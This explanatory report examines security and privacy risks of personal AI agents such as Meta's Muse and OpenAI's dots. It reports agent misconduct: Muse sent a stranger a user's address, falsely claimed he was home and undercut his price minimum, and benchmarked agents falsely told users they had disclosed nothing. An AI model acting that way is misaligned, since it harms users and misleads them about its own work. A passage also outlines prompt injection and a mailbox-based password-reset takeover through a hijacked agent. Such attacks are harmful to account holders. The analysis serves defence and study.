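# Personal AI agents with access to payment, identity and health data: security risks and the concentration of personal information in large platforms

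## What personal AI agents do and what they are given

A personal AI agent is a program that carries out tasks in a person's own accounts, such as email, a bank or an online shop, and keeps working when the person is away. It is built around a large language model, a system that takes in text and produces text, like those behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Other software turns the model's output into actions, and the agent has standing access to the accounts. Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released such an agent, Muse, in September 2026. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, followed three weeks later with a line of agents called dots.

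An agent can do little without access to a user's accounts and data, so both companies invite users to connect a lot of both. This access creates two kinds of risk. The first is that data or money can reach the wrong people because the agent misjudges a situation, somebody attacks it, or the systems that host it fail. The second is that the company that runs the agent, the platform operator, can learn about most of a user's affairs and a fair amount about relatives and colleagues who never signed up.

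### From chatbot to agent

An ordinary chatbot waits for a question, answers it and stops. Agents use the same models but run them in a loop, as Grantham-Philips explained in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026), so one step can lead to the next without a new request from the user. A turn of the loop goes roughly like this:

1. Software puts together a text for the model. The text holds the task, the user's standing instructions, notes from earlier tasks and a list of tools, such as "search the inbox" or "open a web page".
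2. From that text the model works out a plan. It then writes either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a short structured request to use one of the tools.
3. The software checks whether the user allows that action. If so, it runs the tool and collects the result.
4. The result goes into the text, and the model runs again on the longer version.

The loop stops when the model writes a closing message, or when it comes to something the user has to approve.

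The model only writes requests, and other software carries them out, so that software is the natural place to limit what the agent can do. In Muse, a separate agent called the Sentinel enforces the limits. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), nothing Muse does reaches the internet without the Sentinel's approval. Whatever the agent reads, including an email from a stranger, is added to the same text as the user's instructions. An attacker can exploit this by writing instructions into the email, which is called prompt injection.

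A chatbot starts work when somebody types, but an agent can also start on a timer, or when a new email arrives or a price drops. In *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI*, OpenAI executive Fidji Simo wrote that most agents still needed to be told what to do, and that the breakthrough would come with assistants that help without waiting for a prompt. OpenAI's dots work this way. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as working in whatever apps the user has given them access to, and contacting the user only when something needs attention.

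### A household agent

Suppose that Ruth, who lives with her husband Daniel and their son Sam, sets up an agent to pay the electricity bill, book Sam a doctor's appointment and answer routine email. Her agent works the same way as the products now on sale.

A **connector** is a link that lets the agent read from or act in another service. Ruth adds one for her mailbox and one for her bank. The clinic has no connector, so the agent opens the clinic's website in its own browser and fills in the booking form as a person would.

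For each connector, Ruth sets a **permission**, which is what she allows the agent to read or do there, either once or always. She can set permissions for reading and acting separately. For example, Meta lets people decide whether Muse can only read their mail or also send it. Ruth lets her agent read the bank account but not move money out of it. It may answer routine email at any time but must ask her before each payment.

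To get into the clinic's website, the agent also needs a **credential**, meaning a password, key, card number or access token that lets its holder act in an account. An access token is a string of characters that a service issues so that a program can enter without the password. Both companies try to keep credentials away from the model. Meta puts them in a secure store from which Muse can use them without seeing them. OpenAI says dots can do the same with logins saved in the password manager 1Password, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026). A model that has never seen a password cannot repeat it to anyone, but this does not limit what the agent can do once it is signed in. Xcelcor notes that a dot asks for approval when it signs in, then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies. If Ruth approves the clinic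 login on Monday and the session lasts a week, the agent can still open Sam's records on Thursday.

Ruth's agent does this work in a **virtual machine** rather than on her phone, so it can continue when the phone is switched off. A virtual machine is a software-made computer that the operator keeps separate from others on the same hardware. Her neighbour's agent runs in a different one. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine in Meta's cloud. Each dot also has its own computer, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

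Lastly, an agent has **memory**, the notes and records it keeps between tasks and consults later. A language model retains nothing by itself from one run to the next, so the software has to save useful details, such as Sam's penicillin allergy or the fact that Daniel works nights on Tuesdays. Meta gives the example of Muse remembering friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations, and those friends need not be Muse users.

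On the third of the month, a timer starts the agent. It finds in its notes that the electricity bill is due, searches the inbox and opens the power company's email with the $140 bill. It checks the bank account to confirm that the balance covers the bill and that last month's was about the same. It then fills in the card payment on the company's website and stops before paying. Ruth, who is at work, gets a message asking her to approve the $140 payment. She taps yes, and the agent pays, saves the receipt and writes a note for next month.

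### What it holds after a month

By the end of the month the virtual machine, and the services tied to it, contain roughly the following:

- access tokens for the mailbox and the bank, a saved password for the clinic, and browser sessions that are still signed in
- a payment card, or a wallet service that can produce a card number on request
- the permissions Ruth granted in the first week and has not looked at since
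- copies of the electricity bill, Sam's referral letter and a photograph of the family's insurance card
- notes on Sam's allergy, his doctor, Daniel's shifts and the week in August when the house will be empty
- whatever other people wrote to Ruth, such as her sister's account of a divorce
- a log of everything the agent did, with dates, payees and amounts

Meta gives Muse users a complete log of what the agent has done and plans to do. Without it, Ruth could not check the agent's work. The log is also an organized record of her household's daily life.

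The data an agent can access goes back further than a month. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Information, told Grantham-Philips that an agent with access to a credit card takes in its whole transaction history almost at once, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. Similarly, if Ruth's mailbox goes back to 2012, the agent can search emails from that year on its first day. Muse can start with even more data because it also connects to the user's Facebook and Instagram profiles, as Social Media Today reported.

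Ruth's bank already had her payment records, and the clinic already had Sam's medical records. The agent is the first single system to have both, along with the family's correspondence and the ability to act on all of it.

### The products of late 2026

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. People can use it on phones and the web, or message it through WhatsApp. It is free for most uses, and heavier users can pay for a subscription. According to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, it reads email, books travel, fills in forms, negotiates and pays with the user's card. Muse makes payments through Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe. Wheatley's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026) explains that Link issues a single-use card number for each purchase, so the agent never handles the real one.

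Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on an earnings call on 21 October that more than 10 million people had used Muse (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). A Chinese summary of the call, 华尔街见闻's *扎克伯格：Muse六周狂揽千万用户，算力却成最大瓶颈*, adds that the users were in the United States and Canada, that about a quarter of them opened Muse every day, and that more than a quarter shopped with it, spending over $200 per order on average. If the shoppers were a quarter of all 10 million users, a single order each would come to half a billion dollars in six weeks. The summary also reports that Plaid, a company that links bank accounts to apps, called Muse the most active connector it had ever seen. These are a company's figures for its investors, and "used" may mean only once, but the Plaid remark suggests that plenty of people connected their bank accounts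 within weeks of first hearing of Muse. Meta plans to earn money from Muse by charging businesses a fee when it helps them complete a sale.

OpenAI released its agents more slowly. It announced them in *Introducing dots* on 29 September 2026, and on personal accounts only subscribers to the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, could have one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that dots need a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people use them. On 2 December, OpenAI added dots to its $20-a-month Plus plan worldwide and extended them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Dots had not been available there at launch, and Forlini suggested that strict privacy law could be the reason.

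According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), a dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and its user can talk to it in ChatGPT or in the workplace tools Slack and Microsoft Teams. It asks before sensitive actions such as changing a password, permanently deleting data or installing software, and users can add their own rules. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the December release also lets dots fill in saved website logins and, in the United States, make purchases through the payment feature ChatGPT Wallet, with the user approving each one. Dots will soon have their own email addresses.

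Other companies also have agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened a research preview of an agent named Claude Duet on 21 October, according to *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Grantham-Philips found that one early Muse user had disconnected Muse from most of his apps and was trying Grok Bot, from Elon Musk's X, in October.

Some agents are self-hosted, such as OpenClaw, which Wheatley counts among the viral agents that Meta built Muse to compete with. The user installs the software on their own computer, where the memory and credentials stay. But unless the language model also runs on that computer, the agent sends text to a model company at every step.

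Websites, as well as users, can control what an agent has access to. Amazon blocked Muse from its website and told Muse users that "unauthorized AI" breaks its conditions of use, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

### Why more access means more use and more danger

People do get practical help in return. ABC News found Muse users who said it had cancelled forgotten subscriptions, lowered an internet bill, returned products and sorted out parking tickets. Those stories come from social media, where people tend to post successes. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried a dot at its launch, and that trial is better documented. According to the summary in *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), the dot declined a radio invitation that clashed with Newton's schedule, answered a bookkeeper's questions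 and helped fill out a document for an insurance broker. Much of this is the work of a personal assistant, and Simo rightly points out that until now only wealthy people could have one.

An agent's usefulness depends on its access to information. To fill in the insurance document, the dot had to find the lease, look things up on city websites and check budget documents. If it had no access to the files, Newton would have to do the job. Ruth's agent likewise cannot book a convenient appointment for Sam without seeing the family calendar.

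Much of an agent's value comes from moving information between accounts, and the number of possible routes grows faster than the number of accounts. An agent that can read and write in *n* accounts has *n*(*n* − 1) routes, so four accounts give 12 and eight give 56. An agent can use these routes to copy an appointment date from the clinic to the calendar, but it can also leak the reason for the appointment in an email to the user's employer. The connector works the same way in both cases, so only the agent's judgement, or a check by the surrounding software or the user, can prevent the leak.

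Access to one account can also give access to others. Many websites let people reset a forgotten password by email, so whoever controls Ruth's mailbox can probably get into many services that she never connected to the agent. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who specialises in Apple devices, advised people not to install Muse because the access it needs could let attackers "invisibly hijack" a user's digital life, ABC News reported. Veronica Rivera, who teaches at Georgia Tech's School of Cybersecurity and Privacy, told Grantham-Philips that using an agent is like "handing someone your keys and a to-do list". Both the help and the risk depend on what the user gives the agent access to.

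An agent is safer if it asks the user for approval more often, but it then saves the user less work. If Ruth had to approve every email, the agent could only draft her replies, and she would have to check each one before it was sent.

### Outsiders and the operator

These products raise two questions that need different answers, though discussions often treat them as one. The first is who else can get at the data or the money, whether a thief, a dishonest seller, another customer of the same operator, or the wrong recipient of an email. The second is what the operator itself learns, even if nothing leaks.

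A safeguard can reduce a security risk without reducing the amount of personal information that the agent's operator holds. Link's single-use card number keeps Ruth's real card number from a shop with poor security, but the purchase is still recorded in the agent's log on the operator's computer. Separate virtual machines keep the neighbour's agent away from Ruth's files, but the operator runs both machines. Meta promises not to share Muse conversations or the data in the virtual machine with its advertising systems. This promise covers only how the data is used, and the data stays on Meta's computers whether or not the company keeps the promise.

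In September Meta also announced a Confidential VM for later in the year, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it". The announcement implies that the ordinary version gives no such guarantee. Even the encrypted version would not stop an agent running inside it from sending data to outsiders, such as by emailing Sam's referral letter to the wrong person.

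Self-hosting involves a similar trade-off. If Ruth ran OpenClaw on a computer at home, no operator would hold her family's files and passwords in its cloud, but she would have to keep intruders out of that computer herself.

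## How access is granted and what remains after it is withdrawn

Ruth's agent reads her mailbox through a connector and signs in to the clinic's website with a saved password. An agent can also work in a browser where somebody has already signed in. On the user's own computer, the operating system can let it read files and watch the screen. These methods differ in how much data they expose, who can detect the agent, and how the user withdraws access. Withdrawing any of them stops the agent from reading more data, but the agent and its operator keep whatever they have already copied.

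### Access tokens

When Ruth connects her mailbox, the agent's software sends her to her email company's sign-in page. She enters her password there, and the page lists the permissions the agent requests, such as reading or sending messages. If she agrees, the email company issues an access token to the platform operator, and the agent's software includes that token with every request. This procedure is called OAuth. ChatGPT's connected apps use it, according to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*.

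The operator never receives the password, and the email company enforces the limits. If the token covers only reading, the company refuses any request to send mail, even when an attacker has taken over the agent. But the limits are coarse. Permission to read mail normally covers the whole mailbox, so Ruth cannot share her electricity bills without also sharing her sister's letters.

The operator also has its own settings. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that these determine when the model may read from a connected account or act in it, but do not change what the other service has granted. Ruth could set ChatGPT never to send mail while her token still permits sending, in which case only OpenAI's software would prevent the agent from sending it. A token that does not permit sending would protect her better, where the service offers one.

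The email company knows which program is making each request, and most large services list connected programs on a security page. Ruth can cancel the token there or disconnect the mailbox in the agent's settings. Cancelling it at the email company is more reliable, because the token then becomes useless to anyone who holds a copy. Changing her password may not be enough, since some services leave existing tokens valid.

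### Saved passwords and open sessions

An agent that signs in to the clinic with Ruth's password can do whatever she can do there, including reading Sam's test results and cancelling his appointments, because a password does not limit the agent to particular actions. The clinic sees an ordinary login, perhaps from an unfamiliar computer, and may be unable to tell the agent from Ruth.

Xcelcor reports that, besides 1Password, a dot can take a login from ChatGPT's own password manager or the one on the user's phone. Users can also type a password into a form that passes it to the dot's browser without showing it to the model. OpenAI's protections do not cover passwords that users paste into the chat.

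OpenAI also requires the user to take over from a signed-in dot for the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money. But this rule is part of OpenAI's product, and the clinic's website does not enforce it the way an email company enforces a token's limits.

After a login, the website gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that proves on later visits that the browser has signed in. An agent with the cookie does not need the password again, so deleting the saved password does not shut it out. Ruth has to clear the cookies in the dot's browser settings, or sign out all devices on the clinic's website if the site allows it. If a thief has copied the cookie, only the website can cancel it.

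An agent that works in Ruth's own browser, rather than in one on the operator's computers, can use every account she is still logged in to there, including ones she has forgotten.

### Files and the screen

Since macOS 10.15, apps on a Mac have needed the user's consent to read certain files, according to Apple's *Controlling app access to files in macOS*. The Eclectic Light Company's *Permissions, privacy and TCC* (2025) lists the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, cloud storage, removable disks and backups among the protected locations. An app can ask for access to one folder at a time. The user can also turn on Full Disk Access, which gives an app access to nearly everything, including mail, messages and browsing history. This is often the simplest fix when an app has problems, so many apps end up with access they do not need.

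One permission lets an app record the screen, and another lets it operate the mouse and keyboard. An agent with both can read anything the user can display, such as a bank statement or an encrypted chat. Neither the bank nor the other person in the chat can tell that this has happened.

The user can review and withdraw most of this in the Mac's Privacy & Security settings, but the list there omits access granted by picking a folder in an app's file window, which macOS treats as consent. In *Privacy & Security Settings Don't Show Intent-Based Access*, on The Eclectic Light Company's blog, Howard Oakley found that this access continues after the app closes. It lasts until the user types a reset command and restarts the Mac, which few people would know to do.

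### Why a mailbox opens other accounts

Suppose an attacker gains control of an agent that can read Ruth's mail but cannot send or delete any. The attacker has the agent search for old receipts and welcome messages, which show where she has accounts. The attacker then enters her email address on her pharmacy's website and clicks "forgot password". The pharmacy emails a reset link, the agent passes it on, and the attacker sets a new password. If the pharmacy also emails a one-time code as a second check, the agent can read that too.

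Permission to read a mailbox is therefore much more powerful than it sounds. OpenAI requires users to change passwords themselves, which guards against a dot's own mistakes but would not prevent this attack, because the attacker changes the password from another computer.

Codes sent by text message are safer only if the agent cannot read texts. Many people have their phone's texts copied to their Mac, where an app with Full Disk Access can read them. Authenticator apps and passkeys, which are login keys stored on a device, keep the second login check out of the mailbox, unless the website lets an email reset bypass them. Ruth could also have her important accounts send reset links to a second email address that she never connects to an agent.

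### "Ask each time" and "always allow"

When an agent requests access to files in Windows 11, the user can allow it once, always allow it or refuse, according to Windows Report's *Windows 11 AI File Access Triggers Backlash, Microsoft Adds Consent Prompts*. Dots give users a similar choice for websites. "Always ask" makes the dot check with the user before it opens each new site, and OpenAI advises against "Always allow".

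A standing permission covers situations the user did not have in mind when granting it. Matt Robb, whose Muse gave a stranger his home address, had chosen "always allow" for his Marketplace profile. He told Grantham-Philips he had still expected the agent to ask him before sharing the address or accepting an offer.

Asking every time fails in another way. Ashley Zlatinov, Anthropic's head of product public policy, warned at a webinar that a prompt before every access could cause "consent fatigue", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. People already dismiss cookie banners without reading them. Zlatinov imagined an agent asking for approval every 15 or 20 seconds. Ruth would soon approve all of these requests, and the operator could still point to her consent if something went wrong.

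Zlatinov suggested always requiring consent in the really high-risk areas and perhaps letting users adjust the rest. Anthropic sells agents and benefits if they interrupt people less, but she is right that a prompt nobody reads is of very little use. Deciding what counts as high-risk is difficult. Software can easily stop before every payment, but stopping before every sensitive email is harder, because a reply to Sam's school is routine until it mentions his diagnosis, and a person or a program has to notice the mention.

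### Whittaker's argument about the operating system

Phones and modern computers keep apps apart, so a game cannot open the banking app's files. Apple recently made this separation stricter on the Mac. macOS used to ask the user when an app tried to read the data of another developer's app, but macOS 27 refuses by default, and the user has to find an entry in the settings to allow it, according to *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*.

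Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, argues that agents undo this separation. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2025, she described an agent that finds a concert, buys the tickets and tells the user's friends. The agent would need access to the user's browser, payment card, calendar and messaging app. She compared this access to root permission, which gives an administrator control over a whole machine, and said it threatened to break the "blood-brain barrier" between apps and the operating system.

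Signal's encryption makes a message unreadable on its way from one phone to another, but the receiving phone has to decrypt the message to display it. An agent that can read the screen therefore gets the plain text. If the agent's model runs in the cloud, a copy of the message then leaves the phone, which the sender never agreed to.

Muse and dots can do much of their work through connectors on the operator's computers instead of on the user's device. This addresses the concern about device access, since a token for Ruth's calendar does not give access to Signal, but the operator still holds her calendar, mail and card records together.

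Users were already giving ordinary apps Full Disk Access before agents arrived. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, found that the apps with this access on one MacBook included app launchers, a news reader and a football game. Agents add to the risk because they can send what they find to a language model or act on instructions in a stranger's email, which a news reader does not normally do.

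### Apple's new controls on the Mac

Apple raised a similar concern in a notice to developers on 2 October 2026, which *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) reproduces in full. Apple wrote that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed people's files, mail, messages and browsing history "without users' full knowledge and understanding", and that this could also compromise the privacy of the people those users were writing to. It promised new controls that would let users grant such access only "with very explicit user action", and warned that the risks would grow substantially as agents became more capable.

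Heer took the notice as a response to a dispute about Muse. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, had written that Muse read and uploaded his Messages database without permission. Andy Stone of Meta replied that Muse can do so only with both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector. Aten said he had declined the connector and later found it switched on. The developer Jeff Johnson tried to reproduce the events and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. Heer found Aten's account confusing, and it remains unclear how the connector was turned on. Even if Meta is right, Full Disk Access, one of the two permissions that opened years of private messages, doesn't mention messages in its name.

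Voorhees thought Apple's worry about agents was well-founded but found the notice vague, and feared that Apple might reserve Full Disk Access for backup apps. Heer worried about competition. Apple's own assistant, Siri, is already built into the system, and in macOS Golden Gate users who do not want Siri to access an app must exclude it. Heer also pointed out that standard iCloud backups include message histories in a form that Apple can decrypt.

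The controls turned out milder than Voorhees had feared. Pandey (2026) reported on 17 November in *macOS 27.3 gives users more say over what AI agents can access* that the update adds app-by-app permissions and stronger warnings before a user grants Full Disk Access, which users can evidently still do. The controls also cover only what happens on the Mac. If Ruth connects her Gmail account to a dot, OpenAI's computers fetch the mail from Google's without going through her Mac.

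### What stays after the user disconnects

An agent takes in a card's whole history within seconds, as Ebrahim Bagheri pointed out, so a user has very little time to change their mind. If Ruth connects her card at 9:00 and disconnects it at 9:01, the agent may already have years of her purchases. Bagheri also told Grantham-Philips that it can be unclear how developers store such data.

Disconnecting an app from ChatGPT stops future access but does not delete conversations that already used its data, according to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*. Archiving those conversations also keeps the data. Deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, so OpenAI tells users to remove the memory, the original chat and any other source that contains the information, such as a file. OpenAI may keep logs of the deleted memory for up to 30 days.

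With dots, users have less control. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* explains that a new dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory. The user can later turn off sharing between the two, but the dot keeps what it has already received. Users also "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories", according to OpenAI help pages quoted by Xcelcor. If Ruth deleted every chat about Sam's allergy, she would have no direct way to check whether her dot still had a note of it. She can ask OpenAI to delete personal information, but her rights depend on where she lives.

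Meta lets Muse users delete their message history and other information, Grantham-Philips reports, and Muse also has a "forget" command. Deleting a chat does not recall an email that the agent has already sent.

Other companies hold some copies. When ChatGPT uses a connected app, it may share relevant parts of the conversation with that app, along with existing memories if the user's settings allow it, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. Deleting the chat at OpenAI does not by itself delete what the other company received. On personal plans, OpenAI may also use a dot's actions and data from connected apps for training if a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Ruth can switch it off, but nobody can readily remove one person's data from a model already trained on it.

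If Ruth wants her card history gone, she should disconnect the card before deleting the copies, because an agent that still has access can read the transactions again. She also has to look for notes the agent has derived from the transactions. A note such as "spends about $900 a month on groceries" contains no transaction and may well stay in memory after she deletes all the transactions.

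## Disclosure by the agent's own misjudgement

Ruth's agent can disclose information to someone who shouldn't have it even if she sets every permission carefully. If she lets it send email, it can write to Sam's school, and the permission doesn't limit what the email contains. The model determines the content, and it can misjudge what to include without any attack.

The model writes every message from its whole working context, a single text that grows with each turn of the loop. Suppose the agent searches Ruth's mailbox for the clinic's phone number and also finds Sam's referral letter and an email in which her sister mentions the same clinic while describing her divorce. Both are still in the context a minute later, when the agent writes to the school to explain that Sam will be late. Nothing in the text marks the divorce as off limits to the school, so the model has to infer that from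 its general knowledge of how people behave.

It would help if agents read less, but the same email often contains both private and useful details. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tracked 1,175 facts that agents were not supposed to disclose during tasks with email, chat and calendars. The agents came across 79.2% of these facts while doing the tasks.

### Contextual integrity

Many researchers who test agents for such mistakes start from contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting where the information was shared. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which are equally sensitive whoever receives them. A patient can properly share them with a physician but would not expect them to reach a bank's loan officer.

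The theory describes each flow by five parameters, which *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists as sender, recipient, data subject, information type and transmission principle. When Ruth's agent books Sam's appointment, they are:

- sender: Ruth, acting through her agent
- recipient: the clinic's receptionist
- subject: Sam
- type of information: his symptoms and his penicillin allergy
- transmission principle, meaning the condition under which the information passes: in confidence, for his treatment

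This flow is fine, but changing a single parameter can make it inappropriate. If the agent sends the same facts to Ruth's manager to explain why she needs Thursday morning off, the recipient has changed. The manager needs to know that she will be away but should not be told about the allergy. If the agent tells the receptionist that Daniel works nights, to explain why only late appointments suit, the subject is now Daniel. Families differ on whether they would mind that.

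The transmission principle is the easiest to overlook. Suppose the booking form has a pre-ticked box that lets the clinic pass patients' details to a "health partner", and the agent leaves it ticked. The other four parameters are unchanged, but the clinic no longer receives the information about the patient's allergy in confidence.

Contextual integrity is the right test for each message, but the agent can apply it only if it knows the relevant norms. Nobody has written down the norms of Ruth's family, and they may differ from those of other families.

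### Matt Robb's keyboard

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, the Muse user in Toronto whose agent gave a stranger his address, was selling a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse handle his listings for the day. Robb regularly reviews consumer technology, and he told a reporter that he went into the experiment "like a guinea pig" (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*).

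Muse accepted what Robb called a lowball price and gave the buyer the address. The rest of the evening is known mainly from Muse's own account, in a screenshot that Robb shared and Constantin (2026) summarised in *Meta's Muse shared a user's address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 he received an automatic reply, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was not available. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse sent an apology from Robb's account, and Robb learned of all this only late that night.

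Meta's explanation changed as it looked into the case. David Singleton, who works on Muse, first wrote that in similar reports Meta had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer was already there. Meta later told him that he had put his pickup address into a template for replies to buyers, and that his "always allow" permission covered those replies, according to Grantham-Philips' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. Singleton then said that Meta's review had found "no breach of privacy controls", according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026).

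Meta has a point about the address. Robb supplied it for buyers and allowed Muse to answer them without asking him first. He mistakenly thought that answering questions and agreeing to a visit were separate permissions.

But the design made that mistake easy. On Marketplace, a "reply" can accept a price, fix a time and give a stranger the seller's address, and one permission covered all of these. Meta's executives told Axios at the launch that Muse would require approval for more sensitive actions and let previously authorised, lower-risk tasks proceed. Sending a stranger to somebody's home at night is surely one of the more sensitive actions, even if the agent arranges it through an ordinary chat message. Robb says that Meta intends to make the permission prompt clearer, which suggests that the company also saw a problem with it. A gadget reviewer misread the prompt, so many other users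 probably will too.

A clearer prompt would not have prevented the other problems. Muse said that Robb was at home when he wasn't, which no permission entitled it to do. For another item, it seemingly suggested that he would accept $100 less than his minimum, against an explicit instruction. Meta acknowledged the pricing error to Grantham-Philips but did not comment further.

In terms of contextual integrity, the disclosure violated the transmission principle, because a seller normally gives out the address after agreeing to a visit and planning to be in. The sender, recipient, subject and type of information were all normal, since sellers give their addresses to Marketplace buyers all the time. A filter that looked only for addresses would have been little use, because it would also have blocked every legitimate pickup.

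### How often agents leak

One man's experience cannot show how common such mistakes are. Researchers have tried to measure their frequency in tests that use invented people and secrets, and these tests have become more realistic since 2024.

PrivacyLens, which Yijia Shao and colleagues published in 2024, turned privacy norms into short stories and then into simulated records of an agent at work. The model under test read each record and took the final step, such as writing an email. In 2025, AgentDAM, by Arman Zharmagambetov and colleagues, had agents carry out tasks on realistic websites. It put the sensitive data into the task prompt and, as *PrivacyFlow* points out, counted any use of them as a leak, whoever received them. This measures whether an agent uses more data than it needs, but not whether it can judge who should receive the data, such as a doctor rather than a loan officer.

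For *AgentPrivArena*, Wang and Zhang rebuilt 389 of the 493 PrivacyLens stories with working email, chat and calendar software, so the agent had to find the records itself. They counted a task as a leak if at least two of three AI judges found a protected fact in the agent's final action. GPT-5.4 leaked in 33.4% of tasks and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 58.8%. The average across five models was 46.8%.

The largest of the new tests, *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), covers more recent models. It ran 12 agents on 936 tasks in 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and PayPal. In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate. GPT-6 Astra found a sensitive background-check record and passed it to the hiring manager, who did not need it.

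The researchers treated a fact as protected only if a language model classified sharing it as wrong in each of three roles: a person who cares a great deal about privacy, a pragmatist and a person who hardly cares. They also checked that the agent could finish the task without the protected facts. The leaks are therefore fairly clear-cut, at least by a model's classification. Each agent in the table below combines a model with a framework, the software that runs the model in a loop.

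| Agent | Tasks completed | Leaked in a single run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

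These rates don't represent everyday use, because Guo and colleagues first tried each task on another agent, GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenClaw, and kept only the tasks in which it leaked information. They had also reworded the instructions to make agents more likely to disclose too much, without asking for secrets. One kind of rewording, which ordinary users also write, asks for a briefing that the recipient can understand without other documents. If Ruth asks for "a note with everything the babysitter needs", the agent may well include why her sister, the emergency contact, has just moved house.

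Even a low leak rate in everyday use would matter, because agents send many messages. An agent that writes 20 messages a day and leaks personal information in 1% of them leaks about once every five days.

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked in 32.5% of runs. If those leaks were random, about 86% of tasks would have at least one leak in five runs. The actual figure, in the last column of the table, was 46%, so the agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks and handle others safely each time. That makes the failures easier to study, but a user whose routine includes one of the tasks it fails on could see the same leak week after week.

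Leak rates also varied widely with the kind of information. Averaged over the 12 agents, credit-card details leaked in 17.1% of cases and US Social Security numbers in 29.4%, compared with 76.5% for booking details and 84.7% for personal preferences. Models seem to have learned to recognise a card number as secret by its appearance. They may miss sensitive information that looks like ordinary conversation, such as the week in August when Ruth's house will be empty.

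An agent with memory can also disclose facts that are not part of the task. In a small demonstration for *FORGETMENOT* (2026), Google's Gemini sent emails to third parties and included details it remembered from earlier conversations. It disclosed 59 of the personal details tested (71%) at least once, and the overall leak rate was 31.9%. Identifiers mostly stayed private here too, with a leak rate of 10%. The leaked details included a miscarriage, heavy drinking with blackouts, a person's immigration status and a mother's maiden name, which some companies still use as a security question.

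### Leaks that are hard to see

An agent can reveal private facts without stating them. If it tells a friend that Sam can't come on Thursdays "because the infusion unit is only open then", the friend can guess that Sam has a serious illness. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for this by having a curious but honest recipient infer private facts from an agent's reply. Recipients learned substantially more from such hints than from what the agents stated outright.

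An agent can also reveal personal information through its actions on a website. Importing Ruth's records from another health service, for instance, reveals that she has an account there. *AgentTell* (2026) examined this kind of leak in browser agents built on six models. In 34.5% of the 4,663 sessions with a leak, the agent explicitly told the user that it had disclosed no personal details. The agents did better when the link to another service was itself the secret. In 88.1% of the sessions involving a health provider, they typed the data in instead of importing it, which completed the task without revealing the other account.

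A user therefore cannot rely on the agent's own report. Yidan Hu and Ye Zheng at the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT) built a separate tool, AudAgent, that monitors how an agent collects, processes and shares data. It checks this activity against the company's published privacy policy or the user's preferences, and flags apparent risks. According to RIT's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents*, agents running on Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek did not refuse requests to handle Social Security numbers through outside tools, while agents running on GPT-4o consistently refused.

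Refusal is a crude standard because an agent filling in a tax form has to handle the number. GPT-4o is also an old model by now. The comparison with privacy policies is more valuable, but it depends on policies that make specific promises, and Zheng complained that policies are often "too high level". If a policy lets a company share "personal information" with "partners", the tool will find few violations.

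### Instructions

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to be careful with personal information. When Wang and Zhang added a general instruction to respect privacy, average leakage fell only from 46.8% to 43.0%, though the agents did not become less helpful.

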